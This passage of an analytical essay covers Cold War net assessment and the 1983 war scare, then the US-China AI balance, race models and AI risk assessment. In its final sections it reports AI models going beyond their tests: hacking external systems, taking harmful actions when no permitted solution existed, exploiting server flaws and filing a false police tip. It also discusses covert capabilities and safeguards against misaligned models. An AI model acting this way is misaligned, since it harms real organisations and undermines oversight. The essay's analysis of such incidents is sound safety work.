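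KGB officers abroad also had orders to look for American preparations for an attack. The London office reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the London office sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Many officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent what headquarters asked for, and headquarters took their reports as further evidence that it was.

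### Able Archer and the 1990 review

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners, who overestimated the missile's range, thought it could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. The exercise also had new features that year. NATO tested new release procedures and moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads.

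Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Most flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. American intelligence noticed part of this at the time. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had received no warning that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. The full extent of the alert became known two weeks after the exercise ended.

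In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate saying that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that the talk of war was mostly propaganda against the new missiles in Europe. In June the staff responsible for warning of war sent the CIA's director, William Casey, a list of costly Soviet measures that were hard to explain as propaganda, and Casey passed it to President Reagan. A second estimate, issued in August, reached the same conclusion as the first.

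The Board, a panel of outside advisers to the president, had its staff read hundreds of documents and carry out more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike and that analysts had given this possibility too little weight. This was partly because analysts had misjudged the balance, believing that Soviet leaders were confident they could retaliate after a surprise attack. Later simulations suggested that the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been enough to ruin the United States, but Soviet planners had more reason to worry than American analysts had assumed.

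The Board's main criticism concerned procedure. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour and to give it two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The Board offered no numbers, but invented ones show how the two might combine. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the fear is genuine, and that ignoring genuine fear would do 100 units of harm. Suppose that showing needless restraint towards propaganda would do 5. Then

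expected harm from dismissing the fear = 0.15 × 100 = 15

expected harm from taking it seriously = 0.85 × 5 = 4.25

Analysts could therefore think that propaganda was by far the more likely explanation and still advise caution. But a rival who knows this can pretend to be afraid. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, suspected that the Soviet government was trying to divide the Western allies, and cancelling the Pershing missiles would have been a large concession to a bluff. The argument for caution is stronger when the measure concedes little, such as making an exercise look less like the start of a war. Reagan considered another such measure in a diary entry of 18 November 1983, which the National Security Archive quotes. He called the Soviets "so paranoid about being attacked" and wanted to tell them that nobody intended to attack them.

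The agencies had also studied Soviet behaviour, including the alert, without comparing it with American actions, although comparing both sides was the purpose of net assessment. American commanders had wide freedom in how they ran exercises, and some agencies had even used double agents to pass the Soviet Union material that could be read as a sign of American plans to strike first. The Board recommended comparing the two sides' actions but had not done so itself.

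### How real was the fear?

The Board had no access to Soviet archives and interviewed no Soviet officials. Much of its evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, and from intercepted communications that remain partly censored. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the analysts who wrote the 1984 estimates still stand by them.

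The historian Simon Miles has made the fullest case against the Board. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that the KGB's warning project was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, watched Able Archer calmly. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), he maintains that the question has to be settled from archives in the former Eastern bloc. Soviet sources are still scarce. Soon after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov warned publicly that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment", but the warning also served as propaganda. A Soviet strategist quoted by the History News Network remembered "frightening situations" in 1983 but thought the KGB had exaggerated the danger.

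The air alert is better evidence of fear than the speeches, because Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures in secret, and propaganda doesn't work if the other side can't see it. But the secret precautions involved only part of the air force, and American intelligence saw none of the large-scale preparations it expected before a war. The record supports the view that parts of the Soviet military and the KGB were really worried, but not that the Politburo came close to ordering a first strike.

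### What Soviet officials said afterwards

The Board had urged the government to interview Soviet officials while it could. In the early 1990s John Hines, a former Pentagon analyst, interviewed generals, weapon designers and party officials for a project that Marshall's office sponsored. He recorded seven conversations with General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on strategy for the Soviet General Staff. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares the interviewees' answers with declassified American estimates.

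Hines found that most American observers had understood basic Soviet doctrine but some had seriously misjudged Soviet intentions. Soviet officers would have preferred to strike first if war came, as the pessimists believed. But they doubted that they could, so they prepared extensively to launch on warning of an attack or to retaliate after one. They also had a simple and sincere belief in deterrence, though many Americans had denied that they did.

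When a country may launch its missiles on warning of an attack, its false alarms endanger everyone. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a new Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The outside world learned of the incident only after the Soviet Union collapsed. American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and silo strength, however good, would not have revealed the false alarm.

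The interviews also changed the explanation of the Soviet build-up. Defence industry managers had more say than the General Staff over how many weapons the country built, and American decisions made little difference. This supports Marshall's focus on organizations over McNamara's theory of action and reaction. It also weakens the argument of Team B, the panel of outside critics, because if industry managers largely determined the size of the force, its size was poor evidence of a plan to win a war. Hines concluded that American errors had little effect on the arms race but could have misled a president in an extreme crisis.

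Former officials may misremember or flatter themselves, and the interviews do not all agree. Danilevich also described a Soviet "struggle for strategic superiority" after the Cuban crisis. Hines acknowledged his own mistakes. In the early 1980s, many of his colleagues believed that Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To counter this belief, he stressed Soviet plans to win in Europe without nuclear weapons. Some officials took him to mean that the Soviet Union was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

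### What the division of work cost and protected

Separate offices gave some protection against pressure and error. Engineers at Sandia could judge a bomb unsafe without deciding who was ahead in the arms race, and the arms control agency could assess a treaty without relying on the Pentagon's view of it. Secrecy also had a legitimate purpose. Someone who compared every American operation with the Soviet response would have needed to know about exercises, deception and the tracking of Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union learned much about the tracking from one spy ring in the US Navy, and a spy in an office with access to all of these secrets could have done far more damage.

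But secrecy also kept findings from people who needed them. The subcommittee's staff kept even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, a regular member, uninformed about Eisenhower's 1959 study of targets. In 1984 the intelligence officer responsible for warning could not put his doubts into the estimate on Soviet intentions and had to send its drafter a separate memorandum. In 1988 the agencies accepted that the KGB's fears had been real, but they put this in a tightly restricted annex, and that year's main estimate on Soviet nuclear forces repeated the old doubts. Published documents can also be withdrawn. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed Able Archer documents from its published history after a court ruling.

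Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment until 2015, and his independence came partly from having few readers and making no recommendations. An office that depends on one official can still disappear quickly, as the subcommittee did. In March 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, 2025).

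## Can an AI balance be measured, and does a shared danger remove the reason to race?

Cold War analysts could count Soviet missile launchers long before they could judge how accurate the missiles were. Analysts who compare American and Chinese AI can similarly count large data centres from satellite photographs and test any released model, but they know much less about unreleased models, the methods behind them, and how well each developer controls its systems. How important these gaps are depends on how much a lead matters. Even a small lead would be important if the leading country could dominate the other, but being ahead might matter much less if either country's mistake could ruin both.

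### Chips and data centres

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by that of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to estimate China's total, but warns that peak speed is an incomplete measure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, counts computing power much as the CIA once counted missile silos. Its *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses satellite images to assess a data centre that Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that a building was working when its structure was complete and the images showed the coloured traces that moving fans leave on the cooling towers. They estimated electrical power from the cooling equipment and used company statements to help work out the number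 of chips. They lowered the total because about a quarter of the racks in the area were reportedly empty. The resulting estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and 170 megawatts of electrical power.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's computing capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The gap is smaller in electrical power. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers at Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, so the Huawei site has about 18% as much power. The two ratios differ because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent compared with 0.8 at Colossus 2. As with missiles, the choice of measure affects the result. A comparison of how fast each country is building power plants would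 favour China, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that this could help China narrow the gap.

Another way to compare the two countries is by the chips their companies make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by their performance and conclude that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of fast memory to ease by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

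Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China misses. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"; ServerNews, 2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that this rented capacity equals about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out before a US rule of 19 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

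Peak speed also doesn't measure software quality. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training models on Western chips when they can get them.

### The lag between models

Benchmark tests come closer to measuring what AI systems can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Analysts often express the gap between leading and following models as a lag, the number of months since the leaders were as good as the followers are now. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the best American ones are closed. The lag between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the lag between the two countries.

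Several estimates of that lag appeared in 2026. Epoch AI calculated an average from its index. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separated tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Epoch AI also estimated the lag in cybersecurity separately, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

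| Estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| LessWrong post, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| LessWrong post, private tests | 8–10 months |

The lag may be longer on private tests because developers can prepare models for questions they have seen, which raises scores more than ability. Whether a model is open-weight is also an imperfect guide to its nationality. Raschka's figure is for a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

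A lag matters more when the technology is improving faster. If some ability doubled every four months, a country four months behind would have half as much of it as the leader. If it doubled every two years, the same country would be only about 11% behind.

### What the counts leave out

This balance is easier to measure than the nuclear one in one respect, because anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi and test it, whereas American analysts could never test-fire a Soviet missile. But such tests cover only released models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. A developer can use such a model for its own research long before outsiders can test it.

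AI methods are also hard to see. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, because much of the progress lies in data, private code and private computing clusters. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, adds that better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips.

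The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 because aircraft caught radioactive dust on paper filters, and some officials still did not believe it. The Modern War Institute at West Point doubts that anything similar will reveal when a rival has built superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. CNAS still recommends tracking the resources that go into advanced AI and how well it performs. It also points out that a country must apply its AI to gain wealth or power from it, and benchmarks do not measure how AI is applied.

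None of these measures covers how reliably a developer can control its systems. A country could move ahead on most of them by cutting its safety testing and using the time and chips for more capable models. Counts of nuclear forces had a similar gap, since a bomber counted the same whether or not its bombs were safe in a crash.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the two countries' AI projects are vulnerable too, and that this could restrain both countries. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

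A rival would begin with espionage and might then secretly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists because the targets are so exposed. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. They want governments to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They also want data centres to be built far from cities, and inspected to show which ones run only ordinary commercial services.

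MAIM is less like assured destruction than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, and in this respect it is closer to preventive war than to a second strike. A government must judge from outside how close the project is, using measures that are poorly suited to the task. It could act too late to stop the project, or act too early and may attack a harmless one.

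*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such threats might slow AI down but are unlikely to stop it for good, and that they could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missile attacks would be the only threat left, and the paper argues that this would be dangerously unstable.

Some historical evidence also counts against MAIM. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to end American independence, whereas a rival's superintelligence might.

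### Would second place be fatal?

Much of this debate depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could overpower the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. If such an advantage is possible, no country can safely let a rival build superintelligence first.

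James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to carry out thousands of uncertain steps successfully without a rehearsal. The defender could use decoys to fool better sensors and smuggle bombs in to get around better missile defences. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second in AI, countries have much less reason to race.

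Fearon admits he has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash a country's leaders, and he takes no position on AI systems that act on their own. His argument therefore concerns the danger of losing the race more than the danger of a rival losing control of its AI.

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a government might attack a rival's project out of fear of a weapon that will never exist. But he also suggests that China's leaders may be content to let American companies make the discoveries and then put them to better use. A lag of only a few months would make that strategy more attractive. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, similarly doubts that coming second, third or even fourth in nuclear weapons made much difference during the Cold War.

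Other writers oppose restraint because the United States is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argue that China trails in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They expect the Chinese Communist Party to ignore any limits it accepted. They also call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. These are serious objections to an agreement that nobody could check, but they do not show that the leader would be safe, because a country can be ahead and still lose control of its own AI.

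### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

An uncontrolled AI would also harm the country that built it. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than a nuclear strike, and the comparison fits in this respect, because nuclear winter would harm the attacker too. Brundage thinks the shared danger gives the United States and China some common ground, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI entirely.

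Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then ask what dangers the leading country would have to survive to win.

The leader would have to avoid war, because a rival facing permanent inferiority might attack the project before it was finished. The leader could escape this danger if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The project would also be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the contest would have to be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

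The leader would then have to control the AI it had built. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would also probably have improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the leader kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

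Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government might understand all this and race anyway. Suppose American leaders believe that they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. They would build it because that seems less risky.

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. To avoid racing, they think, each side needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With those payoffs, it should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could therefore be useful even if imperfect, though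 the threshold depends on the payoffs, and these are only illustrative.

### Models of a race

Formal models make it easier to see which assumptions produce a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that each choose a level of safety between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At zero, the team considers that victory as good as its own, and at one, as bad as a disaster.

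With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as the follower allows. If it chooses too much safety, the follower can profitably cut corners and overtake it. The most safety the leader can afford, up to a maximum of one, is

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

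Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its lead is small has a reason to give up safety to stay ahead. Better measures of the AI balance could therefore do some harm. Kreps, by contrast, argues that long uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Both could be right, because Kreps mainly worries about wars that start from misjudgement, while Armstrong and his colleagues modelled carelessness in building AI.

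In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that a race can be more dangerous when the rivals are further apart. A country that is well behind may have little hope of winning without cutting corners, so it may take more risks than a close competitor would. If so, a larger American lead would not necessarily make the race safer, even if it gave American developers more time.

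Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why a shared danger might not restrain anyone. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that two countries are deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. *V* is the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* the harm from a disaster and *p* the chance that the AI is safe. Then

payoff for deploying first = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

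payoff for coming second = −(1 − *p*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With *p* at 80%, *I* at 1 and *D* at 20, each country would rather deploy first than come second if winning is worth more than 1.25. But on average, deployment does the winner more good than harm only if winning is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 40 leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper one to 11.25.

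Countries that trust their own safety methods more than their rival's have an even stronger reason to hurry. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first is worth an extra 2 units to it (10% of 20). That is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if winning had no other value.

A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute makes the same case to a general audience and rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. In the AI race Tan describes, holding back does not protect a country from a rival's mistake.

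This conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy its AI anyway and that waiting does not reduce the risk. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which countries decide whether to race at all and can cooperate stably if the danger is large enough. To change the incentives, Tan suggests sharing the winner's gains and making developers pay for the harm they cause. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that no world government could enforce such rules and proposes a voluntary fund instead.

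### An invented example

A simple example with invented numbers shows what happens if holding back does reduce the risk. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and loss of control is worth −*D* to each country. A country that races alone wins 80% of the safe outcomes. If both race or both hold back, each wins half.

| | Chance of loss of control | Average payoff to one country | *D* = 1 | *D* = 2.5 | *D* = 4 |
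|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 0.40 − 0.20*D* | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| It races alone | 10% | 0.72 − 0.10*D* | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Its rival races alone | 10% | 0.18 − 0.10*D* | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Neither races | 2% | 0.49 − 0.02*D* | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

For example, a country that races alone has a 90% chance of a safe outcome and wins 80% of those, which gives the 0.72.

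If *D* is below 2.2, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.2 and about 2.9, each country races only if it expects the other to hold back, because racing against a rival who is also racing adds more danger than benefit. Above 2.9, each country does better by holding back whatever the other does.

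*D* measures how much worse loss of control is than a safe defeat, relative to how much worse a safe defeat is than victory. At *D* = 1, the two differences are equal. A government that expected loss of control to kill everyone might choose a very high value. A government that saw defeat as almost as bad as loss of control would choose a value near zero and race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

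The result also depends on how much danger a country removes by holding back alone. Suppose the chance of loss of control is 20% whether one country races or both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets 0.40 − 0.20*D* if it races and 0.16 − 0.20*D* if it holds back, so it races however large *D* is, as in Tan's model. But if its rival holds back, it does better to hold back too whenever *D* is above about 0.8, which creates the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The same payoffs can therefore lead to their hope or to Tan's pessimism, depending on what a country expects its rival to do.

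### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Now suppose the two countries disagree about the risks. *D* is 4, and one country accepts the risks in the table while the other thinks each is half as large. The cautious country holds back whatever its rival does. The confident country expects a payoff of 0.56 if it races alone and about 0.46 if neither races, so it races. The cautious country would put the resulting chance of loss of control at 10%, compared with 2% if both had held back.

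The cautious country also has little bargaining power. The confident country values a race between the two at only 0.05 and would prefer joint restraint, so a threat to race might persuade it to stop. But the cautious country expects −0.40 if it joins the race and −0.22 if it stays out, so a rival who knows this has no reason to believe the threat. The cautious country could instead offer something in return for restraint, or try to convince its rival that the risk is higher. At the risks in the table, a country races whatever its rival does as long as *D* is below 2.2. If the risks are half as large, that threshold rises to 5.2. A factor of two in a country's estimate of the chance of losing control can therefore determine whether it races.

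## Can the risk of losing control of AI be assessed as weapon accidents were?

Racing to develop AI can make sense for a country if its leaders put the chance of losing control of it at 10% but not if they put it at 20%, and nobody has a settled way to tell which estimate is right. Engineers and officials had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, because they had to judge the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion when none had ever happened. They set numerical limits on the risk, listed the ways an accident could happen and recorded the weapon accidents that did happen. They also brought in reviewers who had not designed the weapons, and drew conclusions from the years without an accidental nuclear explosion. AI companies and outside researchers have begun to do versions of most of these things.

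### Limits on the risk

In 1968 the Pentagon's Carl Walske set a limit of one in a million on the chance of a nuclear explosion in any one warhead accident. AI developers mostly describe the risk in words. The *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low". Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the company thought the risk had grown by half or tenfold.

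Developers also set limits on how capable a model can become before they take further precautions. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August, after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Such a threshold resembles a rule about the yield of a bomb, because it concerns how much damage an accident could do and does not address how likely one is.

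Setting a numerical limit on the risk would be much easier than showing that a model meets it, or even than deciding what to count, which Walske had found hard with warheads. The Army started from the number of accidents it thought the country could bear, and anyone could do the same for AI. If governments would accept one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and five developers each deployed ten new models a year, each model could carry a risk of at most one in 500,000.

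Recent incidents show how much this matters for AI. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic eventually found four such incidents, involving seven test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

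| Runs counted | Number of runs | Runs with serious unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in Anthropic's widest search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Those that the search flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's first search | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

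The widest search includes huge numbers of runs in which the model had no opportunity or no reason to attack anyone. The UK test covered one model on one kind of task, with internet access deliberately turned on, and the institute may have counted milder actions than Anthropic did.

Sandia's designers asked how likely a warhead was to explode once it was in an accident. The equivalent for AI is how often a model breaks the rules when it cannot finish its task otherwise. After the incidents, Anthropic tested this with a faulty exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

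Software is easier to test repeatedly than weapons are. A developer could complete the roughly three million clean runs needed to confirm that misbehaviour occurs no more than once in a million runs. But those runs would measure misbehaviour in only one artificial setting, and someone would still have to judge how often misbehaviour leads to catastrophe.

A limit must also have consequences for a developer that exceeds it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaint and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

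### Routes to failure

Sandia's 1961 list of hazards ranged from parts failing spontaneously to crews firing without orders. Analysts can draw up such a list without knowing any probabilities, so listing hazards is probably the easiest of the nuclear practices to adopt for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already does this. It describes specific pathways to catastrophe and bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight numbered claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a misaligned model from doing catastrophic harm. Critics can therefore see which claims would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

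But the claims can fail together, as the safeguards did at Goldsboro. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer is using a dangerously misaligned model without knowing it, and a 5% chance that the safeguards would not contain such a model. The combined risk is 0.1%. But if models can do more in secret than the developer believes, misalignment is harder to notice and the safeguards are weaker. If the chances are instead 10% and 30%, the risk is 3%, thirty times as high. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its assessment.

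The list can include only routes that someone has thought of. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the July incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the tests connected to the internet. This was a human mistake, the kind of cause that raised the most concern in the 1957 report on accidental explosions. Anthropic had never tested how its models would behave in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

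The incidents also fit poorly into Sandia's categories, which separated equipment that fails from people who disobey. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was simulated. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the network was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

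The two explanations call for different remedies. Engineers can isolate the next test from the internet if the set-up was at fault, but if the model was at fault, similar behaviour may occur even where the network is set up correctly. Analysts who recorded only the company's first explanation would have misclassified these incidents.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It invented a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it as a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

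The site's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

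Two days later Anthropic published the case with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had reached data meant to require a payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and left out names and details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

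The Pentagon was much slower, publishing its official list of serious weapon accidents in 1981, three decades after the first of them. Scott Sagan had warned that organizations hide their failures, but Anthropic could not have reported the Philadelphia failure in August because it did not know about it. A record of an AI system's mistake may sit unread among millions of others, which makes it easier to miss than a plane crash.

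Anthropic's four hacking incidents illustrate the same problem. One took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August, while collecting records for outside investigators. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search caught all four known incidents, but that result alone shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. If it caught 47%, there would be four or five more that nobody had found.

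OpenAI has had a comparable failure. X-Risk Daily reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. It also reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, before any of these disclosures, so readers cannot use it to judge how common such incidents have become. A developer that has published no such reports may have safer models or may not have looked as hard for problems.

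### Review from outside

The closest AI equivalent of the Pentagon's independent safety studies is the work of METR, a non-profit research group that tests models and examines what developers say about the models' risks.

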